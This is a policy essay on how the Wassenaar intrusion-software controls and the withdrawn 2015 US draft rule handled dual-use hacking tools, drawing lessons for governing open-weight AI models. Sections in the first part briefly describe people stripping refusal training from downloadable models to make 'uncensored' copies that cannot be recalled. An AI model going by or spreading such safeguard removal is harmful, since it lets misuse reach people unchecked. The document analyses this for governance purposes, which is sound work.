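# Lessons from export controls on intrusion software for governing open-weight AI models with their safeguards removed

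## Export licences, hacking tools and open AI models

An export control is a law that requires a person or company to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how to another country. For decades such laws dealt mainly with weapons, materials and machinery. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees on common lists of what to control, added tools connected with "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a device's protections to take data or change how programs run. In *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, Korzak (2025) traces the decision to revelations that Western companies, including Gamma International and Hacking Team, had supplied spyware that aided human rights abuses around the time of the Arab Spring. Security researchers, who use many of the same techniques to find and repair flaws, objected that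 the new controls would restrict their work too, and years of dispute and redrafting followed.

Artificial intelligence has since raised a related problem. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Other people then remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the altered copies circulate freely. Anyone who proposes to control those copies can learn from the earlier attempt to control software that both attackers and defenders use, but understanding the lessons requires some knowledge of how export licensing works.

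### Lists, licences and exceptions

The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the committee through which Western states had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India and nearly all European Union countries, but not China or Israel. The members keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military or abusive ones. They take every decision by consensus, and each state alone decides whether to allow a particular export, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page.

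The international list therefore has no legal force of its own. Under COCOM, members could formally review and veto one another's sales. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) stress in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that Wassenaar has no such mechanism. An entry on the list binds a company in Milan or Texas only once the company's own government has written it into national rules, which can happen years after the list changes. The need for consensus also lets a single member block changes to the list. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and arms control, reports that Russia vetoed several additions after the invasion of Ukraine, and that a growing number of states and the EU responded by adopting controls on their own.

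Drafters of control lists describe each item as exactly as they can. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), the entry for shaped explosive charges covers those with more than 90 grams of explosive and a casing at least 75 millimetres across. An inspector could settle most disputes about whether a charge is covered by weighing and measuring it. Software can't be measured this way, so drafters often define it by purpose and control software "specially designed or modified" for some function. According to SIPRI, exporters and officials sometimes struggle to tell whether a program meets that test, and some states apply it more strictly than others.

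In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs dual-use controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first finds the item's classification number, then looks up the destination on a country chart. An X in the box means the item needs a licence to go there. The exporter must also check who the buyer is and what the buyer intends to do with the item, and can then see whether a licence exception applies. If none does, the exporter applies for a licence and officials decide on that particular sale.

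A licence exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a licence if stated conditions are met. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) describe one that lets firms send listed hacking tools to banks, insurers and hospitals in any country not under embargo. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's consent.

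An item that is not on a control list can still need an export licence under a catch-all control, which applies because of who will use the item or for what. An ordinary pump going to a chemical weapons plant is one example. According to SIPRI, the usual triggers are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the means of delivering them, and military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. In 2021 the EU added a catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which SIPRI thinks could cover tools that states had hesitated to list for fear of disrupting legitimate security work. Catch-all controls adapt easily to new products, but they depend heavily on what the exporter knows about the customer, and a person who posts a file for strangers to download usually knows nothing about them.

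Wassenaar controls apply only to transfers. As Korzak points out, they do not cover developing, possessing or using an item, so a programmer can write a listed tool and run it at home without breaking export law.

### When the item is a file

Emailing a program abroad is as much an export under US rules as shipping a machine tool, because BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner". Officials are far less likely to notice the email, since it doesn't go through a port with paperwork. Enforcement therefore has to rely on investigations and specialised audits, some of which use digital forensics. SIPRI adds that some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

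US law goes further and counts some exchanges in which nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in Boston gives controlled source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, letting the colleague read the code on a screen, or talking through it, can be enough. BIS's *Deemed Exports* page explains that the rule does not apply to colleagues with permanent residence. The rule covers controlled technical know-how and source code (the text that programmers write and can learn from), but not object code (the form of a program that a machine runs). A security company with an international staff can therefore need a licence for a conversation between colleagues in the same office.

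These broad controls have one very large exemption, the publication exclusion. The Wassenaar list does not control software or technology "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on its further spread. The US version, *§ 734.7 Published* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), includes material posted on a website open to the public.

BIS gives the example of phone "jailbreaking", in which an owner bypasses the manufacturer's restrictions on a handset. If a company sells a tool specially designed to deliver the code that does this, the tool can fall under the controls, in which case the company needs a licence or an exception to send it to a customer abroad. BIS says the regulations do not apply to the same software if it is publicly available.

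The exemption for public-domain software exists partly for a practical reason. In *Open-source software*, a piece for the campaign groups Privacy International and the Open Technology Institute, Omanovic and Maurer explain that states choose what to list partly by whether they can effectively control its export, which is hard for free software that anyone can copy. A program can count as being in the public domain for export purposes even if it is under copyright and its open-source licence sets conditions. Omanovic and Maurer also warn that the exemption depends on how each state interprets it, since individual governments have tried to control free software in the past.

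The exclusion depends on whether information is open, regardless of how dangerous it is, which leads to some strange results. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of answers for exporters, includes a question from someone who wants to send a colleague overseas a copy of their doctoral thesis on a controlled technology. The questioner needs no licence if the thesis is readily available in the university library, but may need one if it isn't. Another answer covers scientists who withhold part of their results because of security concerns. The withheld part becomes subject to the regulations while the published part does not, so a cautious researcher can take on legal duties that a less cautious one avoids.

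Governments can narrow the exclusion. US regulations, for example, still cover some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make certain firearms.

Critics of software controls cite encryption more often than any other precedent. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption during the "crypto wars" of the 1990s and largely relaxed the controls around 2000, after what Ruohonen and Kimppa describe as failed efforts at home and abroad. Omanovic and Maurer write that the fight still shapes how many programmers see export controls. A distinction from that period survives in BIS's *Part 734*, which exempts a printed book of encryption source code but can still cover the same code on a disk.

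### A flaw found, reported and fixed

The 2013 controls ran into trouble over how security researchers ordinarily work. Suppose a hospital in Lyon hires a Denver firm to do a penetration test, which means attacking the hospital's network with permission and reporting which attacks succeed. One tester finds a vulnerability, a weakness in the hospital's appointment software. The software mishandles a certain kind of message and lets the sender take over the machine.

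She then writes forty lines of code that send such a message and take control. Code that uses a flaw is called an exploit, and hers is a proof of concept because she wrote it to show that the flaw is real. Many bugs that look dangerous turn out to be harmless, and Ruohonen and Kimppa regard a working exploit as the best demonstration that a vulnerability exists.

The tester sends the exploit to engineers at the company in Osaka that makes the appointment software and explains how she built it. They reproduce the problem, fix it and send an update to every hospital that uses the product. Security people call this vulnerability disclosure. She could have sold the same forty lines of code to a spyware company.

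The exploit and the explanation went to Japan, and the tester's equipment went to France. Under the US rules now in force, she needs no authorisation to send the exploit to the vendor, because the controls do not list exploits. BIS treats the explanation differently, because information on how to develop intrusion software can fall under a list entry. The explanation is exempt from control here only because she shares it with people responsible for fixing the flaw so that they can fix it. States negotiated this exemption after the original text of 2013.

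Her testing kit raises a harder problem. Much penetration-testing software is built to deliver intrusion software and direct it once it is inside. The controls describe these same functions, which commercial spyware systems also need. Under US rules, a tester who runs the program from a server in the United States is not exporting anything, and one who carries it on a laptop for a temporary job can usually rely on an exception for tools of the trade. Installing a copy on the client's network may require a licence. Korzak found that one of the main difficulties of the whole effort was finding a workable way to distinguish tools essential for defence from tools for surveillance.

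### Models that anyone can download

A modern AI language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. SIPRI describes the weights as essentially the model's "knowledge". Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and modify it. This is useful for hospitals that cannot send patient records to an outside service, and for researchers who want to study how the model works.

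After its first round of training, a model will try to continue almost any text, including a request for a computer virus. Developers therefore add refusal training, in which they train the model on examples of harmful requests and suitable answers, or reward it for declining, until it turns such requests down. The effects of this training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add other defences, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and can close the accounts of customers who misuse the service, but it has none of these options when someone else runs the model on their own computer.

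People can remove the refusals from an open-weight model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Distributors often label the resulting safeguard-removed model "uncensored".

The original developer also cannot take the model back. It can delete the file from a model host, a website such as Hugging Face that stores models for public download. But copies that people have already downloaded will keep working, since they run without contacting the developer, and anyone who has one can upload it again. In the invented case, the Osaka company could send out an update, and the exploit would stop working wherever a hospital installed it. An AI developer can release a safer version of a model, but doing so does not remove any abilities from the old version.

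Under existing export rules, a trained model might count as software or as technology, and SIPRI says it is open to interpretation how the international standards apply to it. SIPRI also doubts that controls could cover every transfer of widely useful models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. A model that anyone may download and pass on could also plausibly qualify for the publication exclusion, which would exempt it from licensing.

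Hacking tools and models with their safeguards removed are thus awkward to control, because both are files that anyone can copy easily and that both defenders and attackers want. The tester from Denver might well prefer a model that doesn't refuse to discuss exploits, and so might a thief. The question is whether states can restrict the harmful trade in such files without obstructing the people who use them for protection, and whether a licence can do that once the files are public.

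## The 2013 Wassenaar controls: what was listed and what was left out

The surveillance trade first drew wide attention in 2009, after reports that Nokia Siemens Networks had supplied an interception system to one of Iran's main mobile phone operators. The Iranian government reportedly used data from the system, along with information from other tools, to identify opposition activists who were later tortured and unlawfully detained (Bromley 2017, *Export Controls, Human Security and Cyber-surveillance Technology*). The Arab Spring of 2011 brought many more such reports, as documents from fallen regimes became public and journalists and campaign groups traced equipment in Bahrain, Libya and Syria to European suppliers. Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner (2014) cite a Wall Street Journal estimate that the retail market for surveillance tools had grown from "nearly zero" in 2001 to around $5 billion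 a year.

Two of the suppliers specialised in breaking into individual phones and computers. Gamma International sold a family of products called FinFisher, and the Italian company Hacking Team sold one called Remote Control System. Both were for governments only. Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* used catalogues, manuals and contracts published by transparency activists to show that a sale involved far more than handing over a program. In 2010 Gamma and a partner firm, Dreamlab, negotiated to supply Oman with a system that slips spyware into files as people download them. Dreamlab's share included 45 paid days of network analysis, installation and training. In Turkmenistan the same product gave the authorities access to all of the country's international internet traffic. Customers also needed a FinFisher licence for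 every target, at €1,170 or more per device.

Bromley points out that many allegations of harm rested only on showing that an abusive security service used the equipment, because it is extremely difficult to tie a particular product to a particular arrest or beating.

Campaigners still pressed for export controls. Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* describes two years of work that drew on WikiLeaks documents, newspaper investigations, legal action by the human rights federation FIDH and technical research by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member, led the effort in the European Parliament. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2012), a joint appeal with Reporters Without Borders, backed new controls on the day the Parliament adopted a digital freedom strategy that Schaake had steered.

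According to Bromley, governments justified the intrusion software controls by arguing that such tools could damage "international and regional security and stability", and it is unclear whether the Wassenaar Arrangement has a mandate to list anything on human rights grounds alone. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, relayed a Financial Times report that intelligence agencies worried about other states using network inspection technology for espionage. Some surveillance tools were already controlled. Britain had controlled FinFisher's main spyware product because it used encryption, and in December 2012 the Wassenaar states had listed devices that intercept mobile phone signals.

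Britain's 2013 proposal covered what officials called "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)", and it became the intrusion software entries. France's proposal covered systems that monitor traffic across whole networks. The member states approved both by consensus at their plenary meeting in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2013. Maurer (2016) notes that the consensus included the United States and Russia. Ruohonen and Kimppa complain that the states approved the proposals without extensive public debate.

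### What counts as intrusion software

A program must meet both parts of the definition. The first is that its makers specially designed or adapted it to hide from "monitoring tools", or to defeat the "protective countermeasures" on a computer or other networked device. Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques that keep a machine from running code unsafely. Examples on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list include sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the system, and address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker can't easily find them.

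Once past these defences, the program must also extract data from the device, alter data on it, or change the normal path by which another program runs so that the machine carries out instructions from outside. Gamma's spyware, FinSpy, easily meets both parts of the definition because it hides from antivirus software and copies a target's data. An ordinary backup program also copies data, but it is not designed to hide, so the definition does not cover it.

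The definition of intrusion software does not depend on consent. A program that a hospital hires someone to run against its own network can meet it, and so can one that a secret police force plants on a journalist's phone.

The definition of intrusion software excludes some products by name. It exempts debuggers, which let programmers pause a running program and look inside it; tools for working out how finished software functions; and hypervisors, which run several operating systems on one machine. It also exempts digital rights management software, which stops people copying films and games, and programs that owners or manufacturers install to track and recover lost equipment. Several of these might otherwise have been covered. A tracker on a stolen laptop, for example, may need to hide from the thief while it sends back data.

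Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items" Put Security*, objected that the definition describes techniques while the exclusions describe whole products. A debugger, for example, has a graphical interface and a module that diverts another program from its normal path. If a researcher shares the module without the interface, they argued, a reasonable judge might decide that it is no longer a debugger, and so no longer excluded. Advances in debugging tend to happen in such modules.

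### The tools on the list and the software left off it

The states listed the equipment and software used to make and run intrusion software, along with certain kinds of know-how. They defined intrusion software itself but did not put it on the control list.

| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially made or adapted to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
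| 4.D.4 | Software specially made or adapted to do any of the same things |
| 4.E.1.a | Know-how for developing, producing or using equipment and software listed under 4.A and 4.D |
| 4.E.1.c | Know-how for developing intrusion software itself |

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records 4.A.5, 4.D.4 and 4.E.1.c as new. The existing entry 4.E.1.a applies to all equipment and software in the computer category, so it automatically applied to the new items. Another existing entry, 4.D.1.a, extended the controls to programs specially designed to develop or produce those items.

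Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports how officials who had helped to draft and negotiate the text later explained its design. Researchers and antivirus companies constantly send one another malware samples, and a control on malware itself would have hindered this. The officials wanted to control the software on a government's servers that creates spyware, delivers it and sends it commands.

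Oddly, the program on the victim's phone, which does the actual spying, needs no licence under these entries. Anderson concludes this about both FinSpy and Hacking Team's equivalent. But the spyware is of little use to a government without the equipment that runs it, which is controlled, so the omission matters less than it might seem.

Two general notes narrow the entries further. They exempt software that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help from the seller, and know-how that counts as basic scientific research, as well as anything in the public domain. The retail exemption lets some spyware through. Hackers affiliated with states have used Blackshades, a $40 program, against dissidents, and Anderson thinks the controls do not apply to it because the sellers offered it openly. Campaign groups asked the United States to copy both notes explicitly into its rules for intrusion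 software, in joint recommendations published by the Washington think tank New America.

The scope of the controls also depends heavily on the phrase "specially designed", which national officials already interpret differently. Anderson seems mistaken in treating it as a defined term that sets a strict test and excludes tools with only an incidental use for intrusion. The Wassenaar list puts its defined terms in double quotation marks, and "specially designed" appears without them, so it has its dictionary meaning unless a particular entry provides otherwise. Privacy International was more accurate when it wrote that most countries had no definition and that exporters found the phrase confusing.

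### Five items under the 2013 wording

Suppose that, in the invented case, the tester in Denver sends the software company in Osaka only a written report of the flaw. A report is not software, so only the know-how entries could apply. If she describes only which message the appointment software mishandles, she probably hasn't shared know-how for developing intrusion software. But vendors often need to learn how an attacker would use a flaw. If she also explains how to get around ASLR and take over the machine, she is describing how to write a program that meets the definition of intrusion software, and 4.E.1.c can apply.

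The drafters told Privacy International that they had not meant to catch vulnerability reports. Anderson agreed that research into flaws is not necessarily development of intrusion software, but he still warned that researchers would have to think about export law before reporting a flaw to a foreign company. The exemptions do little for a researcher who privately reports a flaw in a hospital's software. Her report is not in the public domain because it is private. Nor is it basic scientific research, which must be "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim", because she wants to get the software fixed.

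Her **proof-of-concept exploit** may or may not be intrusion software. If the forty lines only crash the program, they probably don't meet the definition, because a crash neither extracts data nor lets the machine run instructions supplied from outside. If they defeat a protective countermeasure and take control, they fit the definition closely. Either way, she can send the file to Osaka without a licence, because the list does not control intrusion software itself.

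But she can do this only if the exploit is intrusion software and not also a means of delivering it. Attackers commonly use an exploit to get into a machine and then install a second program that does the spying. An exploit built for that job looks much like software for the "delivery" of intrusion software, which 4.D.4 covers. Anderson rejects this reading, arguing that an exploit is not itself the delivery mechanism. Contributors to Just Security, an online forum on national security law, were less sure, and asked whether a security auditor's rootkit, a program that conceals an intruder's presence, is really different from the code that installs it. The 2013 wording provides no way to distinguish the two.

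**A commercial penetration-testing framework** is more likely to be controlled. Its maker designed it to deliver and direct intrusion software, so 4.D.4 applies on any natural reading, even if the tester means well. Whether the maker needs a licence then depends on the exemptions. Metasploit, a widely used framework, is exempt because it is available as open-source software. A company that sells its product to anyone with a credit card may also be exempt, because it sells "without restriction". A company that sells only to security professionals, to keep its tools away from criminals, can hardly claim that, so it may need a licence when a less careful seller doesn't.

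Privacy International listed penetration-testing products among the main outstanding concerns even after talking to the officials. The law firm WilmerHale warned in *Support Continues to Build for New Export Controls on Cyber Monitoring Technologies* that controls on these products could create substantial compliance problems for American firms that outsource some of their development. Anderson hoped that officials would separate auditing tools from FinFisher by looking at advertising, customers and support contracts. That test would be sensible, but officials would be adding it themselves, because 4.D.4 contains nothing about marketing or customers.

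**A spyware operator's console** clearly falls under the controls. Hacking Team's console lists the infected devices, displays the data collected from them and lets the operator configure new copies of the spyware. This makes it software for generating, operating and communicating with intrusion software, and 4.A.5 can also apply when the vendor supplies it as part of a hardware system. The retail exemption does not apply when a company sells only to governments and sends engineers to install the product. Anderson and Privacy International both regard products like this as the target of the controls.

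A smaller disagreement concerns the support that comes with a console. Anderson thinks that user training falls outside the controls because 4.E.1.c covers only development. He seems to have overlooked 4.E.1.a, which also covers know-how for the "use" of listed software. Even so, once a government has authorised the export of a console, the controls do not apply to the minimum information needed to install and operate it.

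The definition of intrusion software might cover some automatic updaters. An ordinary updater asks the operating system for permission and replaces some files. It alters data on the machine but does not hide or defeat any protection, so it does not meet the first half of the definition. Hot-patching, which engineers use to repair servers that must never stop, changes a program while it runs. Bratus and his co-authors explain that the patching software typically scans the computer's memory to find the pieces that ASLR has scattered, then redirects the program to the repaired code. It could fairly be said to "defeat" ASLR, a word the list does not define. If so, the patch is intrusion software but is not itself controlled, while the server that prepares patches and sends them to customers could need a licence. Just Security's contributors also named updaters among the things that regulators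 would have to take care not to control. In 2017 the Wassenaar states added a note to deal with the problem.

### How far each reading holds up

According to Privacy International, officials said the controls deliberately excluded exploits, malware samples and the reporting of flaws. Privacy International found it plausible that the drafters had tried to protect legitimate research, partly because the British government was spending £860 million over five years to promote its cyber security industry. But it added that each state would interpret the entries for itself, and it had earlier called the definition too broad.

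For files, the wording mostly supports the officials. No entry lists an exploit or a malware sample as such, and a company does not export a controlled item merely by sending a virus to an antivirus laboratory.

The tester may need a licence to explain an exploit that she can send without one. The argument that exploits themselves are not controlled, which Privacy International reported, depends on the words "specially designed", since an exploit that could be useful to a spyware company is not specially designed to deliver or control spyware. Those words appear in entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 but not in 4.E.1.c, which covers know-how for developing intrusion software. The list defines development to include design research and the testing of prototypes, which is a fair description of what exploit researchers do. The wording of 4.E.1.a also ties it to the General Technology Note, which limits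 the controls to know-how "peculiarly responsible" for an item's controlled features. Entry 4.E.1.c has no such tie, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that this limit does not apply there, although the exemptions for public-domain material and basic research still would.

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) criticized the two-step design as a whole in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*, a longer version of the researchers' paper. They accepted the reason for leaving malware samples off the list, but objected that researchers no longer communicate mainly by exchanging samples. Researchers now exchange recipes and tools that find flaws and produce exploits automatically, which are the same items the states had listed.

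The researchers' best example was automatic exploit generation, and on this point they had the stronger argument. A tool that turns bugs into working exploits shows developers which bugs to fix first, but it is also plainly software for the "generation" of intrusion software. A university team that publishes its tool is exempt. However, the July draft explains that industrial versions usually come from start-ups, which can afford the engineering. A start-up that keeps its code private and works closely with each customer would not be exempt.

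Bratus and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the definition of intrusion software covers nearly all the elementary techniques of software engineering. They wrote that it "squarely fits" Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts the functions of other programs and diverts them to new code. Programmers use Detours to monitor, debug and repair software, and malware writers use it too. But the definition also requires that software be specially designed to hide from monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a protective countermeasure, and it isn't obvious that Detours was. The same is true of compilers, which turn source code into working programs. Hot-patching is a stronger example because it has to get around ASLR, a protective countermeasure, to work at all.

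Export Law Blog suggested that the wording might also cover antivirus programs, since these defeat viruses' defences. That seems wrong, because the definition concerns a computer's protections, not a virus's.

Bratus and colleagues also proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning roughly software that sends out data it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or from someone in charge of the computer. A spyware company could hardly avoid this definition, because its customers need the data sent back to them. An exploit that only demonstrates a vulnerability would fall outside it, and so would a penetration test that the client had approved. Consent, which the 2013 definition ignores, would have become the main test. But the proposal would also have left out software that damages or manipulates a system without sending data out, and Britain's original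 title, which included "offensive cyber tools", suggests that at least one government wanted to control more than surveillance.

The states kept their definition, and for the time being each government decided how broadly to apply it. The first American draft rule, in 2015, appeared to confirm some of the researchers' fears.

### The network surveillance entry

France's proposal caused much less trouble. It became entry 5.A.1.j, which covers systems for monitoring internet traffic, but only those that meet every one of several conditions. The system must work on a very large network, such as a national backbone. It must analyse traffic at the level of applications such as email, extract selected content and data about messages, and index what it extracts. It must also be specially designed to search by personal details, such as a name or a street address, and to map the relationships of a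 person or group. Equipment specially designed for marketing or for managing network quality is exempt even if it meets all these conditions.

Few people outside the surveillance business make or use anything that fits this description, which probably explains why Bromley found little debate or confusion about it. A hospital's security tester, for example, doesn't need to map the social connections of everyone who uses a national network.

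The entry therefore missed a great deal. Privacy International thought it risked leaving out some of the systems that most worried campaigners. Anderson found no sign that it would apply to deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of traffic as it passes through a network, even though intelligence agencies were reportedly more concerned about this than about most other technologies. He suggested that officials may have been reluctant to burden makers of ordinary network equipment, who faced plenty of competition from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. He also concluded that the entry would not cover lawful interception systems, the type of equipment that Nokia Siemens Networks had sold to Iran.

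## The US proposal of 2015 and why it was withdrawn

The 2013 controls were in force across the European Union by January 2015. The United States moved more slowly. On 20 May 2015, BIS published its version as a draft and invited comments, although the law did not require it to consult anyone and it normally puts Wassenaar changes straight into US regulations as a final rule. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department and had signed the draft, explained the decision to Congress in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (Wolf, 2016). While drafting the rule, he said, the department had begun to worry that the control on know-how for developing intrusion software reached much further than it had understood, and could damage the government's own cyber defences as well as those of private firms.

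### What the draft would have required

The control entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) follow the Wassenaar wording closely. An American company would have needed a licence to send any of the listed tools, know-how or network surveillance systems to any country except Canada.

BIS proposed to withhold nearly all licence exceptions, leaving little beyond exports to the US government or on its behalf. Many hacking tools contain encryption, and most products with encryption qualified for their own licence exception. Makers of hacking tools would have lost that exception but still had to go through the encryption review. BIS expected to soften the effect by issuing broad licences for certain types of customers and destinations, but it did not say which.

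Some applicants could have expected approval, including those exporting to American subsidiaries in most countries, to commercial partners in allied countries, or to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BIS would have judged most others case by case, taking human rights into account. However, it would normally have refused a licence for anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". The draft defined neither "rootkit" nor "zero-day exploit", though the latter uses a flaw that the targeted product's maker does not yet know about. Applicants would have had to explain how their product excluded such capabilities, or state that it had them. They would also have had to hand over the relevant source code if BIS asked.

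The draft mentions deemed exports only in a question to commenters about how many extra licences they would need. The existing deemed-export rules, which can cover even a conversation between colleagues, would have applied to the new items automatically.

BIS went further than the Wassenaar text in several places. Its draft dropped the retail-software exemption for the new items, as US rules already did for much encryption software. In *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar*, Anderson (2015), Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and three other groups jointly objected that encryption is usually incidental to what a penetration-testing tool does. They added that a US-only restriction would burden American companies without protecting anyone's rights.

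EFF (2015) overstated its case in May when it wrote that the draft lacked Wassenaar's exceptions altogether. The exclusions for published material and basic research remained in force elsewhere in the US regulations. EFF also thought that the draft, read plainly, would control exploits themselves, but the draft's entries leave them out, as Wassenaar's do.

BIS itself added the presumption against rootkits and zero-day exploits. Wolf named Vupen, a French company known for selling exploits to governments, as an intended target of the 2013 controls, along with Hacking Team and Gamma. Since the entries do not list exploits, BIS may have hoped to restrict their sale through its licensing policy. Anderson and his co-signatories read the wording similarly, as aimed at ready-made exploits that companies sell for use in spyware. They still wanted BIS to delete it, because researchers often publish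 a flaw by releasing a new module for a testing framework, and exploit brokers deliver their products in the same form.

A sentence in the draft's introduction probably alarmed researchers most. In it, BIS wrote that the controlled know-how included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Wassenaar's entry has no such explanation, and the phrase fairly describes the everyday work of many security companies.

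### The questions and answers

The draft drew questions as soon as it appeared. On a conference call, Randy Wheeler, the BIS official in charge of information technology controls, said that BIS generally agreed that vulnerability research was not controlled. According to EFF, she then said that the draft would cover any software used to help develop zero-day exploits for sale. EFF objected that researchers use the same tools to write their proofs of concept, so the only difference was whether the exploit was for sale.

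BIS then published answers to at least 32 questions on its website. Bratus (2015), the Dartmouth College researcher who had criticised the Wassenaar definition the year before, replied point by point in an attachment to his formal comment. Some of BIS's answers should have reassured people, since nobody would need a licence to send an exploit abroad, or to explain how to find a flaw and what caused it. BIS wanted to control the know-how for turning a flaw into an exploit that can "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures".

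Bratus replied that vendors need this know-how most. Protections such as ASLR already make many bugs harmless, so vendors leave those until later. They hurry to fix flaws that attackers can reliably exploit despite the protections, and a researcher has to show that a flaw can be exploited this way.

Other answers from BIS confirmed what companies had feared. A multinational would need a licence to send a listed testing tool to its own foreign office, because the draft had no exception for transfers within a company. Security professionals who obtained a criminal exploit kit could also need a licence to share it with colleagues abroad. The deemed export rules would apply to the newly controlled source code and know-how without exceptions.

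BIS knew of no defensive products that the draft would cover, apart from penetration-testing tools, and asked for examples. Bratus offered malware sandboxes, which run captured malware in a sealed environment and communicate with it to learn what it does. Antivirus products rely on these sandboxes, and a literal reading of the draft would cover them because they are specially designed to communicate with intrusion software. He also disputed BIS's view that a tool built to deliver a rootkit or a zero-day exploit was "presumed to be offensive by design". He pointed out that some antivirus programs use rootkit techniques and that "zero-day" often means little more than "new".

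Wolf later acknowledged that the early questions had shown that security specialists and export officials understood the same terms differently. Publishing answers could not resolve this, because the answers explained how BIS read the draft but left its broad wording unchanged, and companies' lawyers had to base their advice on the wording.

### What the critics predicted

Wolf said that by the end of the 60-day comment period, BIS had received more than 260 comments, "virtually all of them negative". The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) later put the number at almost 300.

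Google expected to need thousands of export licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Martin and Willis (2015), a Google lawyer and a member of its browser security team, explained that the company discusses flaws across many countries by email, bug-tracking system and instant message, and sometimes face to face. They thought the proposed rule would sometimes control information about a flaw and its causes, despite BIS's assurance that it would not.

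At a January 2016 hearing of two House of Representatives subcommittees, transcribed in *Wassenaar* (2016), Cheri McGuire of Symantec, a large antivirus company, testified that the company would need at least 1,000 new licences. At the time it needed fewer than a dozen. She said an application would take six months to prepare on average. BIS had estimated that filling in the form would take 58 minutes, and expected the extra technical details to be the sort that applicants usually supply.

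These figures come from companies with an obvious interest in defeating the rule, but BIS could not contradict them, because it had written in the draft that the impact was "unknown to BIS". The real number would have depended largely on the terms of the broad licences that BIS had promised. Depending on those terms, one licence might have covered most of Symantec's internal traffic or very little of it.

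Cristin Goodwin of Microsoft gave the hearing three examples of work that would have to stop while a company waited for a licence. In the strongest, an American software company has a security team spread over the United States, Australia and Japan, and the team wants to build a tool to attack the company's own product before release. BIS's answer about transfers within a company supports this example. Another example, a researcher who shares an analysis of malware with an American vendor, is weaker because nothing leaves the country. The exchange would need a licence only if a foreign national received controlled know-how, and BIS had said that analysing how a program runs was not controlled.

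Iain Mulholland of VMware, another software company, described a flaw that a researcher in Poland had found and reported through a Dutch parent company. VMware's response team worked in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the fix were in India. By his count, nearly every step would have needed a licence, including the one from the United States to Canada, although the draft exempted Canada. He also emphasised exploit code, which BIS had said anyone could send without a licence. His claim about licences holds only for the explanations sent with the code, though a team like his would have sent many of them.

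In Bratus's comment, Iván Arce, co-founder of the testing company Core Security Technologies, described a smaller delay. In his example, an American corporation owns a commercial testing tool, and an administrator at a foreign subsidiary wants to use it to check her 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw. Headquarters can apply for a licence and wait, or run the test from the United States, which probably means loosening the subsidiary's defences to let the traffic in. Attackers could start exploiting the flaw before either was done.

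Commenters also worried about the effect on bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. Google had paid researchers more than $4 million, and its list of the most successful included people from more than 30 countries. Anderson and the human rights groups asked BIS to protect both exchanges within such programmes and penetration tests that a system's owner had agreed to.

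Bratus was most concerned about private communication. His group's work on the security of "smart grid" devices, which help to run electricity networks, had depended on nondisclosure agreements, because manufacturers would not otherwise have given the researchers access to the equipment. The publication exclusion did not cover results that he could not publish, so under the draft he might have needed a licence to discuss them with his graduate students, many of whom were foreign nationals. He also expected trouble at security conferences, where speakers earn money from training courses whose materials they don't release to the public.

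### Posting a flaw or reporting it

Oddly, the draft could have made it easier to tell everyone about a flaw than to tell only the company that could fix it. The publication exclusion would have let the tester in Denver post her forty lines of exploit code on a public website without a licence, along with her explanation of how they get around ASLR and take over the machine. Criminals could then have attacked any hospital that used the appointment software until the company in Osaka produced a fix.

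If she had instead sent the same material to Osaka and agreed to keep it secret, the exploit would not have needed a licence, but the know-how that went with it might have. This follows from BIS's answer to a question about almost the same case, which Bratus reproduces.

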